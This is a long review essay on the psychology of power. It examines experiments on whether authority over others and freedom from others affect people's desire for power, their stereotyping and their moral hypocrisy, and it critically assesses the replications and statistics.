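Van Dijke and Poppe tested what people want by giving them both kinds of power in a game about buying shares. According to *The pursuit of power* (2006), a summary for general readers, hundreds of undergraduates took turns investing with a partner, who was really a computer. The partner set an upper and a lower limit on how much the student could invest, and the student set limits for the partner. The researchers gave some students more control over the partner than the partner had over them, some less, and some the same amount.

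Afterwards the students said they wanted more control in future over their own investments, but not over their partner's. Students who already had far more control than their partner tended to want less of it. A second experiment, in which the partner's decisions conflicted with the student's, gave similar results. Van Dijke and Poppe took this as support for their view that people mainly want to depend less on others.

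The students who gave up control might also have wanted to be fair, or to look fair to the experimenter. And limiting a stranger's investments is a rather unappealing kind of power, so someone who doesn't want it might still enjoy deciding which colleague gets the corner office.

M. Ena Inesi, Simona Botti and colleagues (2011), in *Power and Choice*, proposed that power over others and choice in one's own life satisfy the same need to feel in control. If so, people who lack one should want the other more, and people who have one should gain less from adding the other. They reported six experiments in support. *It's All About Control*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes one in which participants read about being a boss or an employee and imagined themselves in that role. They then considered buying ice cream or spectacles from a shop with three options or one with fifteen.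 Those who imagined being an employee were willing to drive further or wait longer for the bigger selection. When the researchers took choice away in other experiments, participants became keener to hold a powerful position. Having either power or choice left people fairly content, while lacking both left them distinctly dissatisfied.

A boss usually has both kinds of power, so when someone finds it satisfying to imagine being one, the reason could be the authority or the freedom. Lammers, Stoker, Rink and Galinsky tried to separate the two in nine studies in Europe, the United States and India. How much autonomy people felt their position gave or denied them predicted whether they wanted power, but how much influence it gave them did not. Gaining autonomy reduced the desire for power, while gaining influence did not satisfy it.

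When participants could add to either their autonomy or their influence, they more often chose autonomy. People who lacked influence didn't want autonomy more as a result, which makes it less likely that any shortage of power makes people want more of every kind. In another task, participants imagined being offered a promotion to a new title that came with prestige and power but no extra money. Most people would turn it down, according to Melissa Dahl's summary in *New York Magazine*, which is quoted in *Pressemitteilungen & Medienberichterstattung*, a press page of C-SEB, a research centre at the University of Cologne.

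These results fit the recall data well. People under someone else's control reported far less autonomy than people with power over others, so a position of power looks like a way for them to escape that control. People who already have about the usual amount of freedom would gain little or no autonomy from it, and on average they don't seem to want it much. *Cynical people desire power but rarely acquire it* (Stavrova, 2023) applies similar reasoning to people who think that others can't be trusted. Power may appeal to them as protection, because it would make them less dependent on people who might harm them.

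### Would independent people stop seeking power over others?

One hopeful reading of this research is that if people want power mainly in order to be free, those who become independent by other means should lose interest in controlling others. The more independence a society can provide, the less competition for dominance it should have.

The experiments support a narrower claim. According to Leach and colleagues, the 2016 recall data they reused had no neutral group. In those two experiments, people who remembered freedom may have wanted power less because freedom satisfied them, or the comparison group may have wanted it more because they had just been thinking about someone controlling them. The hopeful reading requires the first explanation. If only the second is true, releasing people from a domineering boss would reduce their wish for power, but giving more independence to someone already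 fairly free might not.

A short recall task also can't show how long any such effect lasts. A person who became permanently independent might feel satisfied for years, or might get used to it and find some new way in which other people limit her.

Responses to hypothetical offers are also hard to interpret. Someone who turns down a promotion without a pay rise may not want power, or may think a bigger job isn't worth taking for the same salary. People may also understate their wish to control others because it is more embarrassing to admit to a researcher than wanting more control over their own lives.

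Research from self-determination theory looks more encouraging, but it concerns autonomy rather than personal power. Leach and colleagues cite work in which people high in autonomy had less desire to impose on their romantic partners and took a less forceful approach to conflicts with strangers. Autonomy in this research means acting on motives one endorses, not freedom from other people's control. A man who inherits enough money never to work again gains personal power, but he may not become better at living by his own values or less inclined to impose on his wife.

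Even people who want only independence may have reasons to seek power over others. For example, a farmer who wants to rely on nobody might draw all her water from a stream that her upstream neighbours can divert. She can protect her independence by gaining some control over what they do. Van Dijke and Poppe's own theory allows for this, since it treats power over others as one possible way to reduce one's dependence. People can also gain power over others without seeking it, which depends more on their circumstances than on their motives.

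### People who pay for power

Economists have tested more directly whether people want power over others when their own freedom isn't at stake. In *Preferences for Power* (2020), Pikulina and Tergiman let participants pay a fee to decide how much another player would earn, from nothing up to $16.30. A substantial fraction paid, even though the decision couldn't make them richer or freer.

Gidseg (2025), in *The Allures of Power*, developed the game further with 193 undergraduates at the University of Arizona. Each player and her partner began a round with $12.30. The player could spend up to $2 on power, and the more she spent, the more she could change her partner's earnings. In some rounds she could only raise them, in some she could only lower them, and in others she could do either. The exchange rate also varied, with a dollar buying the right to change the partner's earnings by anything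 from 25 cents to $4. The partner made no decisions, and the player always knew exactly what her own earnings would be.

Over eleven rounds, 24 per cent of the students bought power once or never, and Gidseg calls them selfish because they mostly kept their money. Another 28 per cent, whom Gidseg calls benevolent, bought it repeatedly and never lowered their partner's earnings. The largest group, the capricious 37 per cent, raised their partner's earnings in some rounds and lowered them in others. The malevolent 10 per cent lowered them at least once and never raised them.

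Some of the students may have cared about their partner's earnings rather than power. Gidseg therefore had them play a second version in which they could change only their partner's points, which were worth nothing. Many still bought power, and the benevolent students spent about as much as before. She also let students choose between the unequal result they had paid for and the original $12.30 each. Those who had repeatedly bought power chose the original split in most of these cases. It seems they had paid to make the decision and didn't particularly want the result.

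Students gave up very little money for power. Gidseg paid them for one of fifty rounds, picked at random, so spending a dollar on power in one round cost a student two cents on average. At that price, some may have bought it because they were bored. Quizzes before each part of the experiment make confusion unlikely, but boredom is harder to rule out, especially where students paid to move worthless points up and down.

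*Who wants Power?* (Gomez-Martinez and Herz, 2025) used a stricter test with 1,800 people in Germany, Mexico, Poland, Portugal, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each participant first made ten choices about how to divide points between two strangers. One option always gave each stranger 2,000 points. The other gave one stranger 3,000 points and the other stranger an amount that changed from round to round, which let the researchers estimate the amount that made the two options equally attractive to the participant. Two new strangers then replaced the first pair, and the participant could either pay to choose between the equally attractive options or leave the choice to another person.

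Someone who cares only about how the strangers fare has no reason to spend points on the decision, because she likes both results equally. Her own freedom isn't at issue either, and nobody will admire her, since she decides in private. The researchers could find a point of indifference for 1,514 people. Of these, 41.4 per cent would spend points to keep the decision, 39.8 per cent would spend nothing either way, and 18.8 per cent would spend points to get rid of it. Those who wanted the decision would give up 8.2 per cent of the points they were given, and those who wanted to avoid it would give up 4.7 per cent.

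This evidence is hard to reconcile with the claim that people desire power only to control their own fate. It doesn't refute the 2016 studies, because neither Gidseg nor Gomez-Martinez and Herz made anyone more or less independent. More autonomy might reduce the desire for power in most people while leaving some still wanting to decide things for others. Researchers could test this by making half of a group more independent in some lasting way and then offering everyone the chance to pay for power. Using sudden wealth to make people independent would complicate the results, because money also makes power over others easier to get.

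### What an average leaves out

On average, people in Gomez-Martinez and Herz's experiment would give up 2.5 per cent of their points to keep the decision, but this small figure combines very different preferences. About two fifths wanted to keep the decision noticeably more than that, and nearly a fifth would give up points to be rid of it. An average wish for autonomy can conceal similar differences between people.

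The people who paid more also put less weight on equality when dividing points. They were more favourable to rule by strong leaders or the army, less favourable to democracy, and more comfortable with some groups dominating others. These correlations held when the researchers adjusted for personality and social background. Gidseg, by contrast, couldn't use personality or attitudes to authority to predict which students would help their partners and which would harm them. So we may be able to infer something about a person's politics from her desire for power, but not much about how she would treat a particular stranger.

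Other researchers have studied the same differences through trait dominance, a tendency to be forceful and assertive. Among 220 people in one of Kim and May's samples, trait dominance had a correlation of 0.65 with social power but only 0.27 with personal power. An experiment in *Cheating at the Top* made 72 of 141 participants managers and the others assistants. Managers higher in trait dominance enjoyed the role more and thought it suited them better. Dominant people may want authority for what it lets them do to or for others, and the research on autonomy doesn't imply that independence would satisfy them.

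Suppose a hundred people rate their desire for power on a seven-point scale. Ninety-five give it a 4 and five give it a 7. Everyone then becomes more independent, and the ninety-five drop to 2 while the five stay at 7. The average falls from 4.15 to 2.25, which a researcher would rightly report as a large effect. But if there are five positions of authority to fill, the five people who wanted them most still want them just as much and face much less competition.

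## Does either kind of power increase stereotyping?

Psychologists had reported contradictory results about power and stereotyping for years before anyone compared social with personal power. People stereotype someone when they rely on a belief about what members of a group are typically like instead of on what they could learn about the person. In some studies, people with power did this more than others, while in other studies they were better than others at telling individuals apart. Lai reports that Lammers, Stoker and Stapel blamed part of the contradiction on the word "power", which some researchers had used to mean influence over others and some, implicitly, to mean freedom from others.

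### Why bosses might stereotype

*When Power Does Not Corrupt* (Overbeck and Park, 2001) summarises three reasons Fiske gave for expecting bosses to stereotype their employees. A boss has many employees to keep track of, while each of them has only one boss, so she needs a shortcut. Their pay and assignments depend on her, but she doesn't depend on them. And domineering people may be both quicker to stereotype and keener to become bosses. This last reason concerns who gets power, so evidence for it wouldn't show that power changes anyone.

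Goodwin, Fiske and colleagues tested the theory in experiments published in 2000. In one, some participants had 30 per cent of the say in hiring high-school interns and others had none. Everyone read the applicants' files, two of which contained information that fitted stereotypes of Hispanic people. Participants with a say spent relatively more time on the information that fitted the stereotypes. In another experiment, participants judged how much they would like four people after learning each one's personality traits and college major. People without power relied almost entirely on the traits, while people with power gave the major as much weight as the traits.

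In *Power can increase stereotyping*, Phillips and Guinote (2010) looked for the same pattern among managers and subordinates in the hotel industry. Participants read a mix of information about someone from their own group or another group, some of it fitting that group's stereotype and some contradicting it. They then judged how well the person would suit a particular job. Subordinates paid more attention than managers to the details that set the person apart. When the person came from another group, only the managers' judgments depended on whether the job matched the stereotype.

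These managers had real power, which is an advantage over using an essay about a summer job. But they had probably read more job applications than their subordinates, and may have skimmed these out of habit. We also don't know how someone who was neither a manager nor a subordinate would have read them.

### Why bosses might notice more

Overbeck and Park doubted that managers could do their jobs if they ignored what their subordinates were like. They had 82 students at the University of Colorado play professors or students in an email exchange with four other people, who were really computer scripts. The "students" asked for things such as a meeting or more time, and the "professors" decided. Each participant received 12 emails, each containing one fact that was relevant to the request and one that wasn't. For example, a correspondent had left an assignment until the last minute, and had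 once played on the amateur golf circuit.

Professors later remembered 5.8 of the 12 relevant facts on average, and students remembered 1.6. When shown the facts and asked who had supplied each one, professors got 8.5 of the relevant ones right and students got 4.7. Professors were also better at recognising the personalities written into the scripts, and they saw the four people as less alike.

The undergraduates might have found playing a professor more interesting than playing a student. The professors also had to use the information to reach a decision, while the students could ignore the replies. Overbeck and Park therefore ran the experiment again with 84 people playing judges and attorneys, roles none of them had ever held. The attorneys had to summarise each reply and write down what they would do next. The judges still remembered about twice as many relevant facts as the attorneys,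 5.3 against 2.6.

In a third experiment, with 86 people and half as many emails as before, judges also had to decide how to run the court, for instance whether to hear family cases only on Tuesdays and Thursdays. Attorneys read about the same questions but had no say in them. Judges still remembered more of the relevant facts from the emails than attorneys did (4.7 of 6, against 3.6), but they were no better at matching those facts to people.

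To test whether the judges had simply been too busy, Overbeck and Park ran another experiment in which participants rehearsed digits, a task that occupies the mind but has nothing to do with the job. The powerful participants kept nearly all of their advantage. This suggests that a boss can know her staff well despite a heavy workload, but may stop distinguishing between them when another duty seems equally important, such as cutting costs for head office.

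Stereotyping may also depend on what a boss is looking for. Vescio, Snyder and Butz (2003), in *Power in stereotypically masculine domains*, found that powerful men responded similarly to female and male employees when the men paid attention to strengths that might help them reach their goals. Their stereotypes of women contained no information about those strengths. A boss has more reason to use a stereotype when it seems to describe what the boss is looking for.

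### Does the distinction explain the contradiction?

The kind of power doesn't explain why some of these studies found more stereotyping and others didn't, because participants had social power in both groups. Goodwin's participants had a say over other people's jobs, and hotel managers have authority over staff. Overbeck and Park's professors and judges also had social power.

The studies differ in how the powerful dealt with the people they judged. Goodwin's participants read files on strangers, while Overbeck and Park's professors answered a series of requests from the same four people. Overbeck and Park designed their experiments so that the powerful did not depend on the powerless at all. This makes it hard to attribute the different results to greater independence among Goodwin's participants, an explanation that would bring her result closer to the theory of Lammers, Stoker and Stapel.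 The professors remembered details such as who played golf, even though forgetting them could not hurt their results. Overbeck and Park think that the duties of the role made them pay attention. If they are right, social power may encourage people to pay attention to individuals they don't need, provided they feel responsible for them.

The studies also measured different things. Goodwin and colleagues mostly timed how long people read. Overbeck and Park think reading time is hard to interpret, and their third experiment supports them, because judges spent less than half as long on the emails as attorneys did and still remembered more. But their scripted characters didn't belong to any group that participants were likely to stereotype, so the experiments tested how well powerful people tell others apart and not whether they would use an available stereotype. They also compared high power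 only with low power, so some of the difference may come from people in the weaker role losing interest.

Knowing someone well doesn't always protect her from a stereotype. Overbeck and Park discuss *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins*, a US Supreme Court case in which Ann Hopkins's superiors at an accounting firm found her dress and manner not feminine enough. They had noticed what she was like and held it against her that she didn't fit the stereotype. Superiors like these could do very well on a test of what they remember about a woman and still stereotype her.

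Overbeck and Park also made an early attempt to measure personal power. Before assigning roles in the first two experiments, they gave participants an 11-item scale of how able they felt to act for themselves and control their own outcomes. The scores did not predict how participants later judged people. This is weak evidence that personal power makes no difference, because the scale had a reliability of only 0.60 and measured something closer to personal control than to freedom from other people.

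### The 2009 experiment and field study

For an experiment in *Differentiating Social and Personal Power*, Lammers, Stoker and Stapel had 113 university students do a recall task and then read a short story about a woman. They measured stereotyping by how typically female the students thought she was. They reported that remembering personal power increased stereotyping and remembering social power reduced it. Both memories increased behavioural approach.

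If both prompts increased behavioural approach, meaning that they made people readier to act, the difference in stereotyping is more likely to come from the kind of power. It is then less likely that the groups differed only because the prompt about social power failed to make people feel powerful.

The experiment is a rather indirect test of the theory, though, because the students had no power over the woman in the story and didn't need anything from her. The theory applies only if remembering a time when you depended on subordinates creates a frame of mind that carries over to strangers, including fictional ones. That might happen, but it is a further assumption, and a manager's need to know her own staff isn't evidence for it.

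In their second study, Lammers, Stoker and Stapel asked a large number of people outside the laboratory about the power they actually had, rather than giving them a recall task. They again reported that the two kinds of power were related to stereotyping in opposite directions and to behavioural approach in similar ways. This makes it less likely that the experiment's results depended on something peculiar to writing essays, though the field study can't show whether the power or the stereotyping came first.

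### The replication and the reply

Stapel had fabricated data in other work, so an independent test of this paper was especially valuable. An online atlas of replications lists only one for *Differentiating Social and Personal Power*, by Mayiwar and Lai, who repeated the experiment but not the field study. The atlas records the outcome as mixed.

Mayiwar and Lai's replication had 295 participants, more than two and a half times as many as the original. People who remembered social power again stereotyped the woman less than people who remembered personal power. But neither group differed significantly from the control group, and the effects were considerably smaller than in 2009. The effects on behavioural approach did not replicate.

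Two of the original researchers, Lammers and Stoker (2019), disagreed with these conclusions. In an invited commentary, *Social and Personal Power*, they argue that the replication largely supports their original findings, because it again found different levels of stereotyping after the two kinds of memory and similar levels of behavioural approach. They attribute the weaker results on stereotyping to an unreliable measure, and the lack of an effect on behavioural approach to a change in the instructions.

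The two kinds of power again differed in their effect on stereotyping, and in the predicted direction. This is the best-supported part of the 2009 experiment.

Their point about the unreliable measure is also valid, because random error in a measure makes a real difference between groups look smaller. If half of the variation in stereotyping scores were noise, for example, a true difference of 0.5 standard deviations would appear as about 0.35. Lammers and Stoker conclude that the data are consistent with medium-sized effects, which by convention means about half a standard deviation. But data this noisy may be just as consistent with a tiny effect. And if the measure was as noisy in 2009, it is harder to trust large effects from a study with only 113 participants.

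The argument about behavioural approach is weaker. The 2009 claim was that both kinds of power increase it. Similar levels after recalling either kind of power support that claim only if both levels are higher than in the control group, because the levels would also be similar if neither memory had any effect.

The changed instructions might explain the failure. Recall tasks can be sensitive to small details, as Lammers and colleagues found when they varied how many episodes people had to remember. But this explanation came after the results, and testing it would take a new experiment that gives some participants the old instructions and others the new ones. Without the original result on behavioural approach, we can't be confident that either memory made participants in the replication feel or act more powerful, so the difference in stereotyping might come from something else in what they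 wrote about. For example, memories of having power over others probably contain more people than memories of being left alone, and someone who has just described several individuals may be slower to stereotype the next person.

### Judging the rich and the poor

In Lai's later study, as in the field study, participants rated the power they already had. Three quarters of the 377 participants were women, and they were typically about 50. Lai randomly assigned them to describe either people who struggle financially or people who are very well off.

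Lai wanted a fuller measure of stereotyping than how feminine a woman seems. Stereotypes usually include beliefs about warmth (whether people are friendly and sincere) and competence (whether they are capable and skilful). Many people think of the poor as warm but not very competent, and of the rich as the reverse. Lai's participants generally did too, rating poor people 4.8 out of 7 for warmth and 4.0 for competence, and rich people 3.9 and 4.7. Lai also ended up with a separate measure of agency, which combined working hard, keeping one's finances in order, looking after one's health and prioritising education.

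The table shows the gap between participants' ratings of rich and poor people, in points on the seven-point scale. A bigger gap means a judgment closer to the stereotype. For each kind of power, the table compares participants one standard deviation below the average with those one standard deviation above it. The figures are calculated from the coefficients Lai reports.

| Judgment | Low personal power | High personal power | Low social power | High social power |
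|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth (poor rated higher) | 0.69 | 1.18 | 1.12 | 0.75 |
| Competence (rich rated higher) | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 1.16 |
| Agency (rich rated higher) | 1.12 | 1.23 | 0.91 | 1.43 |

(Lai's text at one point attaches the competence results to the wrong levels of social power, but her coefficients and conclusions agree with the table.)

Personal power made a significant difference only to ratings of warmth. People who felt freer saw the poor as warmer than the rich by a wider margin, which fits the prediction that personal power goes with more stereotyping. Social power made the most difference to ratings of competence. People with little influence over others rated the rich and the poor as almost equally competent, while people with a lot of influence rated the rich more than a point higher. The gap in agency was also larger among people with more influence. Both results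 contradict the prediction that social power reduces stereotyping, and fit Fiske's view that people stereotype others to justify a social order in which they do well.

The only sign that social power might reduce stereotyping is that the gap in warmth was smaller among people with more influence. This effect was barely significant in the main analysis (p = 0.045), but a follow-up test found no significant difference between people with high and low social power, and Lai treats it as no effect.

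Lai concludes that the two kinds of power affect different parts of a stereotype, and that her results don't easily show which kind produces more stereotyping overall. That seems fair, and adding the three judgments together wouldn't settle the question, because the stereotypes aren't equally harmful. A poor man applying for a job would probably prefer an interviewer who thinks he is unusually friendly to one who thinks he is unusually incapable.

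Socially powerful people may also just think well of others who resemble them. According to Lai's coefficients, a one-standard-deviation increase in social power went with a rise of about 0.32 points in the perceived competence of the rich and a fall of only 0.19 points in that of the poor, so much of the wider gap comes from a higher opinion of the rich. Lai considers this explanation but points out that very few of her participants were rich or poor, and only 1.9 per cent reported an income above two million Norwegian kroner. But people can feel a kinship with the successful without earning that much.

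Some of the ratings may not be stereotypes. Lai asked participants to think of people they knew, had heard about or had read about, and someone who runs a company may know rich people who are good at their jobs. "Keeping personal finances in order" is also close to part of what it means not to be struggling financially, so people can rate the rich higher on it without much prejudice.

This study can't confirm or refute the 2009 results because it used different targets and older participants, and didn't assign participants their power. But if social power generally made people stereotype less, we wouldn't expect the most influential participants to give the most stereotyped ratings of competence.

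### Different from each other, but from what else?

Mayiwar and Lai found a difference between social and personal power, although neither differed significantly from the control group. This can easily happen if the control group falls in between. Suppose each group has 98 people, about a third of the participants in the replication, and stereotyping scores have a standard deviation of 1. The personal-power group averages 4.15, the control group 4.00 and the social-power group 3.85. The gap of 0.30 between the two power groups is just large enough to be statistically significant. Each power group differs from the control group by only 0.15, about one standard error of the difference, so chance could easily have produced either gap.

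Such a result leaves three explanations open: only freedom affects stereotyping, only authority does, or they have small effects in opposite directions, as Lammers, Stoker and Stapel proposed. These explanations have different implications for whether power corrupts. If only authority has an effect, a furniture maker who starts working for himself stereotypes his neighbours as much as before, while someone who becomes a manager stereotypes people less.

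The difference would also be modest in practice. With a gap of 0.30 standard deviations, a randomly chosen person from the personal-power group would stereotype more than a randomly chosen person from the social-power group about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The field study is the only evidence that the two kinds of power also have opposite effects when people really hold them.

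Personal power may increase stereotyping more than social power does, but we can't assume it is worse in other respects. People can stereotype others without harming them, and Cislak et al. (2018) found the opposite pattern for aggression and exploitation.

A larger experiment could distinguish the three explanations. It would need about 700 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift of 0.15 standard deviations from the control group. The total, 2,100 people, is roughly seven times as many as took part in the replication.

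## Does either kind of power increase hypocrisy?

In *Power Increases Hypocrisy* (2010), Lammers, Stapel and Galinsky call someone a hypocrite if he demands that other people keep moral rules and then breaks those rules himself. A man who cheats on his taxes and doesn't mind others doing the same may be dishonest, but he isn't a hypocrite. *When Fast Thinking Meets Bad Emotion* (2025) distinguishes two forms of hypocrisy. People can apply double standards, judging an act more strictly when others commit it, or they can say one thing and do another. Lammers, Stapel and Galinsky reported that power increased both.

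### Five experiments on Dutch students

In the first experiment, 61 students did the recall task, writing about either having or lacking power. Half of them then rated how acceptable it is to overstate travel expenses. The other half rolled two ten-sided dice in a closed cubicle and reported the result, a number from 0 to 99. They got that many tickets in a lottery with prizes of €100, €50 and €25. Nobody else saw the dice, so the researchers couldn't tell who had cheated, but a group of honest people should average about 50.

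In the dice task, students who had remembered having power claimed more tickets than those who had remembered lacking it (p = 0.04). In the travel-expenses task, those who had remembered having power judged overstated expenses more harshly, though the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.08). But no student did both tasks, so those who lied about the dice might have been lenient about travel expenses. Each group also had only about 15 people, and two entirely honest groups of that size would differ by ten tickets or more about a third of the time.

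In the next three experiments, 172 students rated how acceptable offences were on a nine-point scale. Some judged another person's offence, while others imagined committing it themselves.

In the speeding experiment (42 students), some participants played prime ministers in a simulated bureaucracy and could direct others, who played civil servants. The researchers then asked whether someone late for an appointment may break the speed limit on a quiet road. In the tax experiment (88 students), they used the recall task again and asked about leaving spare-time earnings off a tax return. In the bicycle experiment (42 students), they used a word-search puzzle meant to bring power or powerlessness to mind, and asked whether someone too poor to buy a bicycle may keep one that a thief has abandoned instead of taking it to the police.

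The table shows the average ratings, including those from a fifth experiment in which the researchers also varied whether power felt legitimate. Higher numbers mean participants found the offence more acceptable.

| Offence | Own, high power | Own, low power | Others', high power | Others', low power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding | 7.63 | 7.23 | 6.33 | 7.33 |
| Undeclared income | 7.57 | 6.84 | 6.63 | 7.70 |
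| Found bicycle | 4.43 | 3.16 | 2.93 | 4.70 |
| Found bicycle, legitimate power | 6.90 | 4.38 | 5.09 | 4.69 |
| Found bicycle, illegitimate power | 3.87 | 4.29 | 6.00 | 5.07 |

In the speeding, tax and first bicycle experiments, powerful participants rated their own offence between 0.9 and 1.5 points more acceptable than someone else's. Powerless participants rated their own speeding and other people's almost the same, and judged themselves more harshly than others in the tax and bicycle experiments. Lammers, Stapel and Galinsky hadn't expected this reversal, which they named "hypercrisy".

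A double standard can widen because people judge others more strictly or because they judge themselves more leniently. When the researchers pooled these three experiments, they found both, but power had a larger effect on judgments of others. It accounted for about 17 per cent of the variation in those judgments and 7 per cent of the variation in judgments of oneself.

### When power feels undeserved

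Lammers, Stapel and Galinsky thought that powerful people feel entitled both to tell others how to behave and to take a little more for themselves. If so, power that feels undeserved shouldn't make people hypocritical. In the fifth experiment, 105 students wrote about a time when they had or lacked power. The researchers asked some to choose a time when this was legitimate and others a time when it wasn't. All the students then judged the case of the abandoned bicycle.

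Again, people who recalled having legitimate power rated keeping the bicycle 1.81 points more acceptable for themselves than for someone else (p = 0.06). Those who recalled having illegitimate power rated it 2.13 points less acceptable for themselves than for someone else (p = 0.01). Neither powerless group showed a significant gap.

Among students who wrote about legitimate positions, the powerful were slightly more lenient with others than the powerless were (5.09 against 4.69). The two groups differed mainly in how readily they excused themselves. Each group had only about 13 people, so chance could have hidden some extra strictness among the powerful. Still, the experiment doesn't support the claim that power makes people stricter with others, which was the larger effect in the previous three experiments.

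Guilt may explain part of the reversal. A student trying to remember power she wasn't entitled to might think of bullying her younger brother, or of getting a job through her uncle and being put in charge of people who deserved it more. She may then judge herself harshly because she has just remembered behaving badly. Adjusting for mood didn't change the result, but the researchers had asked about feeling happy or sad, not about guilt.

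The experiment also concerns whether people feel entitled to their power, which may have little to do with how they got it. A dictator who took power in a coup may be certain he saved the country. Lammers, Stapel and Galinsky suggest that gossip and ridicule could restrain powerful people by making others doubt that they deserve their position. That would probably work better on a head teacher who hears what the staff think of her than on a dictator whose staff are afraid to tell him.

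### How firm is the evidence?

The experiments had no neutral group, which is an especially serious problem here. Lammers, Stapel and Galinsky suggest that hypercrisy was weaker than hypocrisy because people are somewhat hypocritical by default, out of self-interest. If so, the powerful participants may have behaved as people normally do, while remembering or playing a powerless role made the others more self-critical. The title's claim that power increases hypocrisy would then be wrong, even if the paper's data were accurate.

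The results are also statistically fragile. The paper presents seven gaps between how people judged themselves and how they judged others as evidence of hypocrisy or hypercrisy, and all seven have p-values between 0.01 and 0.06. Large, reliable effects would usually produce some much smaller values. Some of the printed statistics for the tax and bicycle experiments imply the wrong number of participants. These look like slips, because recalculating the group differences gives roughly the same results.

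Francis (2014), in *The frequency of excess success for articles in Psychological Science*, audited 44 articles that the same journal published between 2009 and 2012. In 36 of them, the experiments succeeded more often than would be likely given their effects and sample sizes, which can happen when researchers leave out failed experiments. Van Boxtel and Koch (2016), in *Reevaluating excess success in psychological science*, object that the result depends heavily on which experiments and tests are counted, and that Francis wrongly flagged one of their articles. His audit is a reason to be cautious about papers from that period with several small, successful experiments, but it can't show that any particular finding is false.

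An independent replication would be more informative, particularly since Stapel fabricated data in other work, but no one appears to have published a direct replication of the hypocrisy experiments. The closest is a test of an earlier finding by Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno, who reported in 2007 that people forgive a wrong more readily when a member of their own group commits it. Lammers, Stapel and Galinsky borrowed the pair's method of comparing judgments of oneself and others. *Preregistered Replication and Extension of "Moral Hypocrisy"* (Robertson et al., 2024) tested the 2007 finding with 610 Americans in arbitrary groups and 606 Democrats and Republicans. It didn't reproduce the original results, although it did find some favouritism in the arbitrary groups and some hostility to political opponents. These experiments didn't involve power, so they mainly show that double standards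 are harder to demonstrate than the early papers suggested.

### Power over others or freedom from them?

Even if the 2010 results are sound, they don't show which kind of power makes people hypocritical. The recall task asked about power over other people, but a student who remembers running a scout camp may also remember being unsupervised. The participants who played prime minister had both kinds of power, since they had civil servants to direct and nobody above them.

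The check on whether people felt powerful also combined the two kinds. Participants rated how influential, leading and independent they felt, and how dependent, subordinate and unimportant. Someone who felt influential but closely supervised could get the same score as someone who felt free but had no influence. In the fifth experiment, feelings of power and legitimacy together accounted statistically for the effect on hypocrisy, but power was again measured by this combined score. Separate results for "influential" and "independent" would at least have hinted at which kind of power mattered.

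No published study appears to compare the effects of social and personal power on hypocrisy. The answer here is therefore an inference from the reasons Lammers, Stapel and Galinsky gave for expecting power to affect it. They gave different reasons for strictness towards others than for leniency towards oneself, and the two sets of reasons seem to require different kinds of power.

### Strictness towards others

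Lammers, Stapel and Galinsky expected powerful people to be strict with others because powerful roles carry a recognised right to judge. Teachers, judges and police officers use social power when they set and enforce rules. The insurance manager has to decide whether to warn a clerk who is late for the third time, while the furniture maker has no staff to warn and no right to discipline his neighbours.

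They also noted that powerful people voice their opinions more freely, and this could come from personal power. A person whom nobody can dismiss or punish can safely say what he thinks of other people's conduct. He may not hold them to higher standards than anyone else does, but he will say more when they fall short.

Their case rested partly on earlier work by Lammers and Stapel, who reported in 2009 that power makes people favour moral rules, while powerlessness makes them look more at consequences. In 2024, researchers in Britain and China repeated one of those experiments with 99 people. After the recall task, participants read about a doctor who learns that a young man will die within nine months from an incurable disease that won't make him suffer. The man's girlfriend begs the doctor not to tell him until after the couple's recently booked trip to Africa, but hospital rules require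 doctors to tell patients as soon as possible. On a scale from 1 (wait) to 9 (tell him now), people who remembered having power averaged 6.96 and those who remembered someone having power over them averaged 5.70.

Power explained about 5 per cent of the variation in the answers. It's unclear how that compares with the 2009 result, because the replication paper gives the original effect as 0.27 on two different statistical scales, which would mean power explained either 27 per cent of the variation or about 7 per cent.

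The same researchers then asked 196 employees of a Chinese government department and three companies about a father who takes confidential work home, against company rules, because he has an urgent deadline and nobody else can look after his three-year-old. Employees with subordinates were less willing to excuse him than employees without any, even after the researchers adjusted for age and length of service. This is probably the best evidence that social power goes with strictness, since power here meant only having people to supervise. But having subordinates explained just 2 per cent of the variation in answers, and perhaps people who insist on rules get promoted more often.

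The effect disappeared when lives were at stake. In one experiment, 145 people imagined a runaway train heading for five men, whom a bystander could save by switching it to a side track where it would kill one man. In another version, the five and the one were sculptures, and the bystander had agreed to look after the one. Participants who remembered having power were less willing than powerless participants to sacrifice the sculpture, by 0.64 standard deviations, but power made no significant difference to judgments about the men. In a similar experiment, 214 students judged whether to push a man or a sculpture off a footbridge. Powerless students and a control group were more willing to push the sculpture than the man, while students who had imagined being a managing director made no significant distinction. This suggests that power, not powerlessness, produced the difference. But a life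 is worth more than a sculpture in many ways, so bodily harm may not explain why the effect disappeared.

The offences in the 2010 experiments were all fairly ordinary, so power may not make people harsher judges of, say, assault. Favouring rules isn't in itself hypocrisy, since a manager who never excuses lateness may always arrive on time herself.

Bertram Gawronski and Skylar Brannon found in 2020 that people in a powerful role became more sensitive to moral norms, while people who remembered having power became less so. This would make sense if strictness comes from the duties of a role, since remembering power involves no duties. But then it's puzzling that remembering power made participants in a 2010 study harsher about other people's tax returns.

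### Leniency towards oneself

Lammers, Stapel and Galinsky thought that disapproval normally restrains self-interest, and that people who feel powerful care less about disapproval. This explanation fits personal power better than social power. The furniture maker can ignore a neighbour's disapproval because he doesn't need the neighbour. The manager has more influence than he does, but she cares a great deal about her director's opinion and may also worry about her staff's annual ratings of her.

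One of the papers they relied on, *Power Reduces the Press of the Situation* (Galinsky, Magee and colleagues, 2008), treats this freedom as part of power, which it argues is partly "the capacity to be uninfluenced by others". In one of its five experiments, 52 students completed word fragments, and some students' answers included words related to power, such as "boss" and "authority". All the students then saw example names for pastas, nuclear elements and painkillers and invented their own. Those who had completed the power words avoided the examples' endings in 40 per cent of their names, compared with 18 per cent in a neutral group. In other experiments, powerful participants conformed less to other people's opinions and, when negotiating, were guided more by their own values than by their opponent's reputation.

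However, people who pay less attention to others don't necessarily become lenient with themselves. If they follow their own inclinations more closely, those who are scrupulous might become more so. Freedom from disapproval should make people more lenient with themselves mainly if they had been behaving well to avoid it. Inventing an unusual name for a painkiller is also very different from not caring whether people think you are a cheat.

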